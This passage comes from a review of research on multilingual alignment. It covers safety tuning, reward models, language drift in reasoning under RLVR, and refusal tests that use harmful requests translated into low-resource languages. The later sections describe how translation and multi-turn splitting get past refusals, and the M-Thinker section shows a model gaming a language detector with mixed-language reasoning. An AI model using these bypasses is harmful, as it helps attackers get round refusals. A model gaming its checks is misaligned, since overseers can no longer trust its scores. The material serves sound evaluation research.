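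With RLOO, adding four languages raised the margin in unseen languages from 7 points to 19. The two averages cover different sets of languages (22 and 18), so the comparison is slightly uneven. Better transfer may also explain only part of the gain. Outside English, each training pair compared an answer written directly in the language with one machine-translated from English, and the translated answer lost 91% of the time. The multilingual data could therefore teach the model to avoid stilted, translated-sounding prose, which it could not learn from the English pairs.

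In this experiment, "unseen" means only that a language was left out of the preference tuning. Aya 23 had already learned to follow instructions in all 23 languages, so only the preference tuning had to transfer.

### Safety training in low-resource languages

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) report the least encouraging results in *The Language Barrier*. After finding that GPT-4 gave more harmful answers in low-resource languages, they looked for the cause by tuning the base version of Llama 2 7B on a public set of human preferences about safety. They translated the data into four high-resource languages besides English (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu), following the grouping used for Meta's translation system NLLB. One version received instruction tuning on all ten languages. Another also received reinforcement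 learning afterward, with a reward model trained on the translated preferences. They also tested Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own aligned version.

GPT-4 classified the replies to harmful prompts as harmful, harmless (a refusal) or irrelevant. The table's harmful rate excludes irrelevant replies, so it differs from the compliance rate, which counts every request. All figures are percentages.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
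|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Instruction tuning, ten languages | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Same, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Instruction tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in high-resource languages and by about 10 points in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning then reversed part of this reduction in both groups. A further test used one training language at a time. Data in a high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, and data in a low-resource language helped in neither group.

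Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck lies in pretraining. The base model was about equally harmful in high- and low-resource languages, so they reason that the gap opened during alignment. The alignment data covered all ten languages evenly, so they rule out a lack of alignment data as the cause. They infer that the model had seen too little text in the low-resource languages during pretraining to learn from the safety examples.

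Equal amounts of data can still differ in quality. A fairly small translation model produced all the non-English training data and also translated the test prompts and replies. If it translates poorly into Kamba, the Kamba safety examples are poor too, and that alone would make tuning on them fail.

The researchers also tested their explanation by applying the same instruction tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than with Llama 2 in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the extra pretraining helped a little but did not narrow the gap between them.

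The harmful rate alone can mislead because it leaves out how often the model gave a relevant reply. Llama 2 Chat gave one to 90.8% of prompts in high-resource languages and 36.8% in low-resource ones. Multiplying these shares by the average harmful rates suggests that it gave harmful answers to about 32% of all harmful prompts in high-resource languages and about 21% in low-resource ones. Its relevant replies were more often harmful in low-resource languages, but it gave so few of them that it produced fewer harmful answers overall.

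The experiments on toxicity and helpfulness support a weaker version of the pretraining argument. English detoxification helped least in the languages with the least pretraining text, and Dang's team saw transfer in languages that Aya 23 already handled well. Pretraining seems to limit how far alignment can spread, but alignment training can still help in low-resource languages, where Meta's tuning lowered Llama 2's rate of harmful responses by 23 points.

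### Why detoxification may transfer more easily than refusal

Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier findings that refusal transfers poorly. The base model cannot explain the contrast, because both they and Shen's team tuned Llama 2 7B. The languages explain some of it, since only Shen's team tested low-resource ones, and the tasks also differ.

In the toxicity test, the model continues a piece of text and passes if the next 20 tokens contain nothing toxic, whether or not they make sense. After tuning, for example, mGPT continued a hateful Spanish prompt as if it were a quotation in a news report. Making a small set of insults and obscenities less likely is enough to pass the test, and the same neurons promote such words in many languages.

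Refusal requires more steps. The model has to understand the request, recognise that helping would be harmful, and decline. If it misreads the request, the process fails at the first step. A dangerous answer may also contain no offensive words, so reducing the activity of the neurons for toxic language would not stop it.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies also used different training data and methods. A fair test would train one model on both tasks and measure both in the same languages.

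### How well reward models judge other languages

Reinforcement learning depends on the reward model, which also has to work in each language. Researchers test reward models on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the marked answer higher, so random guessing gives 50%.

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* is a position paper by Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) at the machine-learning conference ICML. They report that reward models reach only 49% to 50% in low-resource languages, and argue that this makes alignment after pretraining "structurally ineffective" there. Only one of the two sources they cite for the figure contains it.

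That source is Shen's study, whose multilingual reward model scored 49.4% in low-resource languages and 63.3% in high-resource ones. A second version, with extra training examples, scored 49.9% and 65.9%. The figure comes from one experiment with a reward model that was mediocre even in high-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues write that the result holds "regardless of model scale", which a single experiment cannot establish. Elsewhere, they acknowledge that the figure comes mainly from Shen's team and needs replication.

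*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated an English test of about 2,900 pairs of answers into 23 languages and ran about 25 reward models and judges on it. Average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese, well above chance. Accuracy was about 3% lower than in English for general language models asked to compare two answers, and more than 8% lower for dedicated reward models and for the implicit rewards of DPO-tuned models. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in all 23 languages.

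These results don't contradict the 49% to 50% figure, because they cover other languages. According to *Lost in Translation* (2026), which extends the benchmark to images, none of the benchmark's 23 languages is low-resource. Lucas and colleagues say one result that would refute their theory is a reward model trained only on high-resource data doing equally well on the benchmark's low-resource languages. If the benchmark has no such languages, it can't be used for that test.

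*Relic* (2025) reports that open reward models could not reliably separate safe from unsafe answers in low-resource Indian languages. In Bodo, the scores for the two kinds of answer overlapped heavily. This suggests that reward models can fail badly in such languages, but 50% is not an established general figure.

English preference data can work surprisingly well for languages with more text. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained some reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs and others on machine translations of the same pairs, then tested them in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. In every language, the models trained on English had higher average accuracy than those trained on the language itself, by 2.6 to 6.0 points.

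The researchers suggest that English training disturbs the base model's representations least. In their measurements, training on Korean made the model's internal representations of different languages the most alike, which may erase useful distinctions. Translation errors could also have weakened the non-English data. The advantage of English training was also uneven. In Chinese, it raised accuracy on reasoning by 17 to 27 points but lowered it on ordinary chat by 11 to 14. On safety, it was better in all four languages, by up to 4.5 points.

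Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to choose training pairs for DPO. Tuning on the English reward model's choices worked better than tuning on the target-language reward model's choices in three of the four languages, and equally well in Chinese.

### Reusing English preferences

If a model already has good preferences in English, a developer might use them to label answers in other languages. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, did this with a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through DPO in English. The model writes ten answers to a Spanish prompt. It then scores each Spanish answer as a reply to the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to answer in Spanish. The score is the implicit reward minus a penalty for length:

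$$R_c = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x_{en}')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{en}')} - \alpha |y|,$$

where $x_{en}'$ is the English prompt with the instruction, $|y|$ is the answer's length and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a new training pair for DPO in Spanish, and the whole process can repeat.

Yang and colleagues checked the labels against GPT-4o's judgements on 100 pairs per language. Across Spanish, Russian, German and French, the two agreed about 65% of the time. Agreement fell to 56% when the model scored answers under the original, non-English prompt, and to 47% when it first translated the answers into English. A conventional reward model trained on real multilingual preferences reached 62%, which is too close to 65% to tell which method is better with so few pairs. Despite the noisy labels, two rounds of training raised the model's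 win rate by an average of 12.7 points across these four languages and English.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, combine language and quality in one ranking. Where Cross-Lingual Optimization compares two answers to a prompt, their method, cross-lingual ranking preference optimisation, ranks four in this order:

1. a good answer in the user's language
2. a good answer in English
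3. a bad answer in the user's language
4. a bad answer in English

The ranking part of the loss is

$$\sum_{i \text{ above } j} \Delta_{ij} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right),$$

where $s_i$ is the implicit reward of answer $i$, and the weight $\Delta_{ij}$ depends on how much the two answers differ in value and on where the model currently ranks them. With only two answers and a weight of 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

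The team used a ranking method to tune three base models on translations of 3,000 preference examples, holding out a tenth for testing, and compared the results with plain instruction tuning. The ranking method won 62% to 69% of comparisons in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean. It did less well in Swahili and Bengali, as these win rates (in per cent) show.

| Base model | Language | Ordinary DPO | Cross-Lingual Optimization | Ranking method |
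|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Swahili | 38.1 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Bengali | 35.7 | 30.9 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Swahili | 47.0 | 44.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Bengali | 36.9 | 33.3 | 55.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Swahili | 27.3 | 35.4 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Bengali | 24.6 | 18.0 | 48.6 |

Ordinary DPO did worse than instruction tuning alone in all six cases, even though the training data included the language being tested. Cross-Lingual Optimization also did worse in every case, although the paper that introduced it reported a 65% win rate for Llama 2 in Swahili. That paper used more than twice as much data and a different judge, so the method's advantage may depend on the experimental setup.

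No method helped Llama 2 in either language, which fits the pretraining argument that a weak base model limits what tuning can do. But with Llama 3, the choice of tuning method alone changed the Bengali win rate by about 20 points. The tests measured answer quality, not safety. Later methods apply similar ideas to the safety gap.

### Translating the reasoning in safety examples

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their safety examples include reasoning as well as a refusal. Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, tested whether translating the reasoning in these examples helps. The experiment, a five-week course project, used about 1,000 safety examples and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in the user's language. It covered English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

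On StrongREJECT, a test of refusal under pressure, the untuned model behaved safely 37.4% of the time on average. Tuning on English examples raised this to 66.0%. Translating the prompts but leaving the reasoning in English raised it to 80.5%, and translating the reasoning as well gave 82.6%.

Most of the improvement over English-only tuning came from translating the prompts, although Al Sahili emphasises the benefit of translating the reasoning. Translating the reasoning as well added only 2.1 points on one test and 1.0 on another. The experiment used one small model and an automatic judge, so differences of that size could easily be noise.

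English-only tuning raised the average over five languages by 28.6 points. English alone could have contributed at most 20 points, even by going from 0% to 100%. Some refusal behaviour must therefore have transferred to the other four languages, although the translated examples added a good deal more.

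## The language of reasoning under reinforcement learning

The small model in Al Sahili's experiment wrote its reasoning, or chain of thought, in the user's language. Many other models reason in English or in a mixture of languages, whatever language the question is in. English training examples are only part of the cause. Developers train reasoning largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the final answer is correct. Unless the developer adds another reward, the model can reason in any language that leads to correct answers.

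### How rewarding correct answers selects a language

A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at each question, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

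Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose a model attempts a Ukrainian maths problem eight times. It reasons in English twice and gets both right, and it reasons in Ukrainian six times and gets one right. $A_i$ is about 1.29 for each correct attempt and about −0.77 for each wrong one, so it averages 1.29 for the English attempts and −0.43 for the Ukrainian ones. Training therefore pushes the model towards English, even though the reward doesn't depend on the language.

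Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the point formally. The expected reward depends only on the probability that the model gives the right answer $y$ to a question $x$,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z),$$

where $z$ runs over every possible reasoning text. Two models can reason in completely different ways and earn the same reward. Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR sets no limit on how far the reasoning can depart from human language. Instruction tuning on written-out reasoning does set one, because the model has to imitate the reasoning as well as the answer. They leave open whether mixing languages counts as such a departure, since bilingual people do it too.

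*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), previously titled *Cross-lingual Collapse*, describes what happened when researchers trained small models with GRPO on translated school maths problems. The table shows accuracy and the share of words in the question's language, both in per cent, before and after training.

| Model | Language | Accuracy | Words in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
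| Llama 3.2 3B | Chinese | 62.0 → 69.4 | 95.5 → 94.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Thai | 58.3 → 74.6 | 94.2 → 84.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8 → 70.9 | 82.9 → 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Chinese | 62.1 → 63.4 | 92.3 → 92.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Thai | 36.6 → 68.3 | 87.2 → 8.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8 → 39.7 | 98.8 → 99.3 |

Llama switched from Ukrainian to English between about the 100th and 250th training steps, just as its accuracy rose sharply. A third model, OLMo 2 1B, was pretrained mostly on English and abandoned all five languages tested. The researchers class Thai and Ukrainian as lower-resource, but resource level does not predict which of the two a model will abandon. Llama's accuracy improved by about as much in Thai, which it mostly kept, as in Ukrainian, which it dropped, so a large gain does not require switching to English.

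Harder problems make a switch to English more likely. After 2,000 training steps on the school problems, Qwen still used Korean for 94.0% of its words. With harder problems mixed in, that share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on a separate set of hard problems rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. Some of this gain presumably came from practising on harder material, so the figure overstates the benefit of English.

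### DeepSeek-R1 and the language-consistency reward

The usual remedy dates from early 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding only correct answers and the layout of the reply. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, perhaps because the base model's training data were mostly in those two languages.

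For its successor, R1, the team added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the reasoning in the target language}}{\text{all words of the reasoning}}.$$

This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. The team had optimised R1 for Chinese and English, and warned that it might still reason and even answer in English when a user wrote in another language.

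DeepSeek added the language reward to the other rewards. The later *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) multiplied the other rewards by it, so reasoning in the right language cannot make up for an answer that scores zero. Both of the paper's models learned to reason and answer in Cantonese. In average benchmark score, the larger one was within 1.2 points of an earlier version that could do neither.

In the Ukrainian experiment with Llama, a language-consistency reward almost completely prevented the switch to English, but accuracy rose somewhat less than it did without the reward. Whether this smaller gain is avoidable depends partly on whether mixing languages helps a model reason.

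### Whether mixing languages helps

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared models from different stages of training on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. When the problems were in Chinese, the base model Qwen2.5-32B switched languages at least once in 14.8% of its answers. The instruction-tuned version did so in 8.8% of its answers, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), did so in 77.4%. When the problems were in English, QwQ switched in only 0.6%.

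Released models differ in more than one stage of training, so this comparison is suggestive at best. The researchers' test of DeepSeek's models also contradicted DeepSeek's account, since R1-Zero mixed languages less often than R1. They suspect this happened because they generated answers by always taking the most likely next token. Better evidence comes from versions of another model saved during a single training run. Mixing increased as training went on, and attempts that mixed languages earned more reward than single-language attempts at the same question.

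Most switches were brief. Only 4.28% of the tokens in QwQ's answers to Chinese problems were in English. The model often used an English technical term, such as "undefined", which takes one token in English and two in Chinese. Sometimes it switched entirely after getting stuck, but often still failed to solve the problem.

To test whether mixing languages helped, Li and colleagues blocked every English word during generation but allowed mathematical notation. Accuracy on the Chinese version of MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. But on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, QwQ did better when restricted to Chinese. Its pretraining data probably included many such questions in Chinese, yet the model still tended to switch to English. They then trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help and used it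 to guide the model, which raised accuracy by 2.92 percentage points.

Mixing languages can help, but a model does not always switch at the right moments. The 5.6-point loss also includes the effect of suddenly restricting a model that had learned to reason in both languages. A model trained to reason in Chinese from the start might lose less.

Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, examined over 80,000 reasoning texts. Reasoning mostly in English and switching languages accurately correlated with correct answers, while dense switching correlated with wrong ones. These correlations don't establish cause. Problem difficulty could explain part of them, because Li and colleagues found that QwQ switched more in longer answers, which tended to be for harder problems.

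### Selecting Chinese without rewarding it

English has no special status in RLVR. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which Chinese reasoning led to reward. They labelled easy multiple-choice science questions "A" or "B" and tuned a small Gemma model on two patterns. In one, the model reasoned in English, answered the A questions and refused the B questions. In the other, it reasoned in Chinese and did the opposite. After tuning, the model reasoned in Chinese about 40% of the time on both kinds of question.

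The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to B questions alone, rewarding only the correct final answer. The model came to reason in Chinese on 97% of B questions and 95% of A questions. Accuracy rose from 38% to 87% on B questions but fell from 55% to 11% on A questions, because the model had learned to refuse A questions when reasoning in Chinese.

The experiment shows that rewarding a model's answers can select the language it reasons in, and that other behaviour can change with that language. If a model's safety behaviour differed according to the language it reasoned in, training on maths could therefore change that behaviour too. The experiment does not show that ordinary training links language to refusal, because the link here was artificial.

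### M-Thinker and the fooled detector

DeepSeek's reward gives partial credit for reasoning that is partly in the target language. *Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule to train its model, M-Thinker. The language reward is 0 if the reasoning and the answer are both in the language of the question, and −1 otherwise. Each is checked with a program called langdetect and passes only if the program detects that language and no other.

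A second reward, for alignment with English, encourages good reasoning. Another language model compares the intermediate results in the reasoning with those in M-Thinker's own correct English solution, and gives a score $R_{\text{align}}$ between 0 and 1. The total reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the layout or the language is wrong,} \\ R_{\text{correct}}\,(1 + R_{\text{align}}) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

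where $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer in the wrong language therefore scores worse than a wrong answer in the right one.

Zhang and colleagues report nearly 100% language consistency after training, while the smaller of their two starting models had averaged 21% across ten languages. However, they measured consistency with the same test they used as the reward, so it is impossible to tell from the score whether the model had learned to fool the detector.

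A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose a reply to a Thai question has ten lines, six in Thai and four in English. Suppose also that the detector treats each line as evidence of 1,000 to 1 for the language it is in, and multiplies the evidence together. The odds in favour of Thai over English are then

$$\frac{1000^6}{1000^4} = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ to } 1,$$

and the detector reports Thai with a probability of 0.999999. That number expresses confidence about which single language fits the text best, but only 60% of the lines are Thai. The reply passes, and if its answer is correct and its alignment score is 0.9, it earns 1.9. A correct reply entirely in Thai with an alignment score of 0.5 earns only 1.5, so training favours the mixture.

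In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report this behaviour in a version of M-Thinker they trained themselves. Its reply to one Thai question was full of Chinese and English words, often in the middle of Thai sentences. The answer was correct, and langdetect gave a probability of 0.9999995 that the reply was Thai.

Wang and colleagues attribute the mixing to the combination of rewards, since a model can raise its alignment score by copying the English solution and pass the language detector by including a little Thai. A simpler bonus for replies in the right language, without the alignment reward, largely worked as intended. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but *AdaMame* (2026), from a second group, reports similar mixing. It found more than one language in 56.7% of the starting model's reasoning texts,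 and in 70.2% after one round of M-Thinker training and 82.0% after two. Some of these texts received a perfect consistency score under the measure used in earlier studies, which recorded only the main language. *AdaMame* instead combines line-level and word-level pass rates, as Marchisio's team did for ordinary replies.

Wang and colleagues' own method checks the language of each line separately. They first translate 30% of the lines in English reasoning examples so that the model learns to alternate between languages. During reinforcement learning, they raise the share of lines that must be in the user's language from 10% to 95%. A correct answer earns 1 point, or 1.1 if it also meets the current language target, so correctness always matters more than language.

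A model could still mix English into long lines, and the lines did grow longer. The researchers used another language model to check the longest line of each reply and found mixing in only 0.7% to 1.6% of these lines. On two maths tests with two sizes of Qwen3, average accuracy was at most 2.3 points below that of models trained for correctness alone, which reasoned mostly in English. The two groups started from different tuning data, so this difference only approximates the accuracy lost by keeping the reasoning readable.

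Wang and colleagues treat language mixing as a temporary stage. They contrast it with language-mixed chain of thought, which permanently keeps English as the main reasoning language and leaves selected terms in the user's language.

### When the answer slips as well

English reasoning would matter less to users if the answer were always in their language. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (August 2026), Shafique and Marchisio tested whether models answer in the user's language, using maths problems at four levels of difficulty in eight languages. They told each model to reason and answer in the language of the question.

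DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's output, kept using the required language fairly consistently as the problems got harder when that language was English, Chinese or Russian. In Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu, its use of the required language dropped abruptly from one difficulty level to the next. The table gives the results for two of these five languages, in per cent.

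| Language | Level | Accuracy | Reasoning in that language | Answer in that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Low | 47.5 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| Bengali | Medium | 50.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Swahili | Low | 4.5 | 89.9 | 85.3 |
| Swahili | Medium | 35.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The model solved far more of the harder Swahili problems than of the easier ones. The most likely reason is that it had stopped reasoning in Swahili. Measuring only accuracy would have hidden this switch and overstated the model's ability in Swahili.

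When the researchers let two models reason in any language but required answers in the language of the question, the models did not reliably answer in that language. On the hardest problems, the language consistency of the answers fell below 90% in six of the eight languages for the DeepSeek model and in seven for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning.

These models are small, and a larger one, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, avoided the problem. It never reasoned in Arabic, even when told to, but at the highest difficulty it answered in the required language at least 90% of the time in all eight languages. A model can therefore reason in English and still answer in Arabic, but it has to learn to do both.

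### Training in eleven languages

If reinforcement learning in one language improves reasoning in others, developers may not need to train in every language. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this question covered here, *GRPO Beyond English*. They trained nine small models on puzzles and maths tasks, in each of eleven languages separately and in all eleven together. Some versions received an extra reward for reasoning in English, and others for reasoning in the language of the prompt.

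Gains transferred widely between languages. In the versions rewarded for English reasoning, training on Spanish prompts improved results on French tasks by 24.6 points on average, compared with 25.6 for French prompts. Swahili tasks benefited less from training in other languages, improving by 32.2 points with Swahili prompts, 20.5 with Telugu prompts and 17.3 with English ones.

Averaged over the nine models, for each of the ten non-English training languages, some other non-English language was a better source than English. But the models still reasoned in English about 90% of the time, so this result concerns the language of the prompts and does not show that English is a poor language to reason in.

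Leaving out English prompts also made some models worse at hard maths. The three Qwen3 models that had already been post-trained lost 12 to 16 points on average, even in the language they had just trained on. Training on English prompts mostly prevented this loss, so English may be more valuable for preserving existing skills than for spreading new ones. However, the team ran each experiment only once and did not penalise the models for moving away from their starting point. Such a penalty might have limited the loss.

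Training in one language also left it ambiguous which language models should reason in, as English-only instruction tuning does. Models were rewarded for reasoning in the prompt's language, but those trained in only one language reasoned in that language on 51.0% of questions in new languages and in the question's language on only 35.0%. Models trained on all eleven languages consistently reasoned in the question's language, even when it was absent from the training.

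### Strong reasoning or readable reasoning

The argument for reasoning in English is that users get more correct answers. Dobler and colleagues put the average advantage at 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model, for languages included in the training. The advantage was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German, so the speakers who would gain most from English reasoning are often those whose language the model handles worst. These averages leave out the least promising cases, because the team rewarded reasoning in a language only if the model already used it at least 2.5% of the time.

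Sullivan and Koller make what seems to be a more general argument, proving that limiting how far a model departs from human language also limits the reward it can reach. The proof does not establish that readable reasoning has to be less accurate, because its measure of departure covers the answer as well as the reasoning. A model that reasoned in perfect Thai would still depart without limit from the human distribution as it became certain of the right answers, because people sometimes get answers wrong. Sullivan and Koller also say that the proof does not show how large any loss would be in practice.

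A drawback of reasoning in English is that a student who reads only Thai cannot find the faulty step in a solution. Developers also read the reasoning to check what a model is about to do, but English suits many of them, so the language they need is not always the one the user needs. Reasoning that mixes three languages, like M-Thinker's Thai reply, is bad for both, because a reader must know all three to follow it.

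Reasoning in the user's language is a sensible default for languages such as German and Japanese, where the measured loss of accuracy is small, provided the developer trains for it instead of forcing it afterwards. In Swahili or Telugu, requiring it could give users far fewer correct answers. For those languages, it seems better to let the model reason in English and train it separately to answer in the user's language, with an explanation of the steps the user needs to check.

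## Tests of refusal with translated harmful requests

Anyone with access to a finished assistant can test its refusals in another language without knowing how the developer trained it. In the standard test, researchers translate a set of harmful English requests, send each version to the assistant, and have a judge (a person or another language model) mark each reply as a refusal or an answer. Because the requests are the same in every language, an assistant that answers more of them in Zulu than in English suggests that refusal has not fully carried over. Many studies count unsafe replies instead, which gives a similar figure but excludes answers that are harmless or useless.

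### The first tests

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests from the public AdvBench dataset into twelve languages. They translated GPT-4's replies back into English and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 answered 0.96% of the requests in English and 79.04% in four low-resource languages combined.

In the combined figure, a request counts as answered if GPT-4 answered it in any of the four languages. This fairly measures the risk from an attacker who can try several languages, but it overstates the risk in any one of them. The table gives the separate results in per cent.

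| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 |
| Zulu | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 |
| Hmong | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 |

The average for a single low-resource language was about 35%. The combined rate was 21.92% for four medium-resource languages and 10.96% for four high-resource ones. GPT-4 refused very few requests in Hmong, but it did not answer most of them either. Its unclear replies included nonsense, misreadings of the request and offers to translate.

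For the MultiJail dataset, Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine other languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 0.95% of the English prompts, 3.60% of those in high-resource languages and 10.16% of those in low-resource ones. The figures for ChatGPT were 0.63%, 4.34% and 14.92%. Both models were about three times as likely to give an unsafe reply in a low-resource language as in a high-resource one.

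*All Languages Matter* introduced XSafety, a dataset with 2,800 items in each of ten widely spoken languages. Professional translators proofread the machine translations. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 1.0% in English and averaged 15.9% in the other nine languages, with a high of 37.4% in Bengali. Google's PaLM 2 had a higher unsafe rate in English, 10.3%, but a smaller increase, averaging 18.7% in the other nine. These are not rates of compliance with harmful requests, because some items test other things, such as whether a model can pick out the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question.

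### Later commercial models

Translation alone now works less well against commercial assistants. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on MultiJail prompts in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to more than 10% of prompts in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model gave harmful replies least often in English.

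They contrast these results with a rate of 83.49% for ChatGPT in Swahili, which they attribute to Deng's team. Translation alone cannot have produced that rate, because ChatGPT averaged 14.92% across its three low-resource languages and had 28.25% in Bengali, which leaves at most about 16.5% for Swahili. The higher figure seems to come from a separate test in which Deng's team added an instruction written to defeat safety training. The improvement since 2023 is therefore probably real but much smaller than the comparison suggests.

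The new test was also small, as Marx and Dunaiski kept only 47 prompts, chosen because their machine translations scored well. The language of the prompt clearly affected how often models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies, but its effect on harmful replies was not statistically significant. In a second test, which spread the harmful request over several turns of conversation, the models' harmful response rates in English ranged from 52.7% to 83.6%, so a user who takes this approach has little need to translate the request.

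English is not always the safest language in single-turn tests either. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 model configurations and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

Governments have also begun to run such tests. One, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with partners including Japan, Kenya and the UK, used more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, cites it in the brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) as evidence that safety training can weaken outside English.

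### Ten models in 79 languages

The widest test by number of languages appeared in October 2026. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, evaluated ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. A model that already answers harmful requests in English will probably answer some of them in Zulu too, and translation is not to blame for those. The study therefore counts only requests that the model handled safely in English:

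$$\text{bypass rate} = \frac{\text{requests with a safe English reply and an unsafe translated one}}{\text{requests with a safe English reply}}.$$

Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests. Model A replies safely to 90 of them in English. When those 90 are translated into Zulu, it gives unsafe replies to 27, so its bypass rate is 27/90, or 30%. Model B replies safely to only 60 in English and gives unsafe replies to 15 of those in Zulu, so its bypass rate is 15/60, or 25%. Model B has the lower bypass rate even though it gave unsafe replies to 40 of the requests in English.

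In the study, the ten models' mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, so safe behaviour in English did not guarantee safe behaviour in these languages for any of them.

The order of the models is much less certain. Migone calculated the rates under three conditioning schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though their replies stayed the same. The invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose Model A also replied safely in English to all 60 requests that Model B handled safely, and that only 9 of A's 27 unsafe Zulu replies were to these 60. On the shared requests, A's bypass rate is 9/60, or 15%, and B's is still 25%, so A now ranks first. A's other 18 unsafe replies were to requests that B had failed in English, so the first calculation included those requests in A's rate but not in B's.

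Conditioning on one safe English reply can also inflate the bypass rate. If a model's replies vary between attempts, some requests get a safe English reply by luck and would get an unsafe one on a second attempt. Researchers can't separate these cases from the effect of translation unless they also measure how often a second English reply is unsafe.

Bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across models. The shared ordering of languages is confounded by translation defects, so some families may look risky partly because the translation system handles them badly. The differences between models in this pattern were statistically significant and remained under every control Migone applied.

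Fernando Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data (Welo Data, 2026), which sells multilingual training data for AI and so has an interest in the result. Welo Data (2025) had already announced a study with nearly the same title, also covering ten models and 79 languages, with its data scientist David Harper as lead author. Migone's paper is probably a later analysis of that experiment, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

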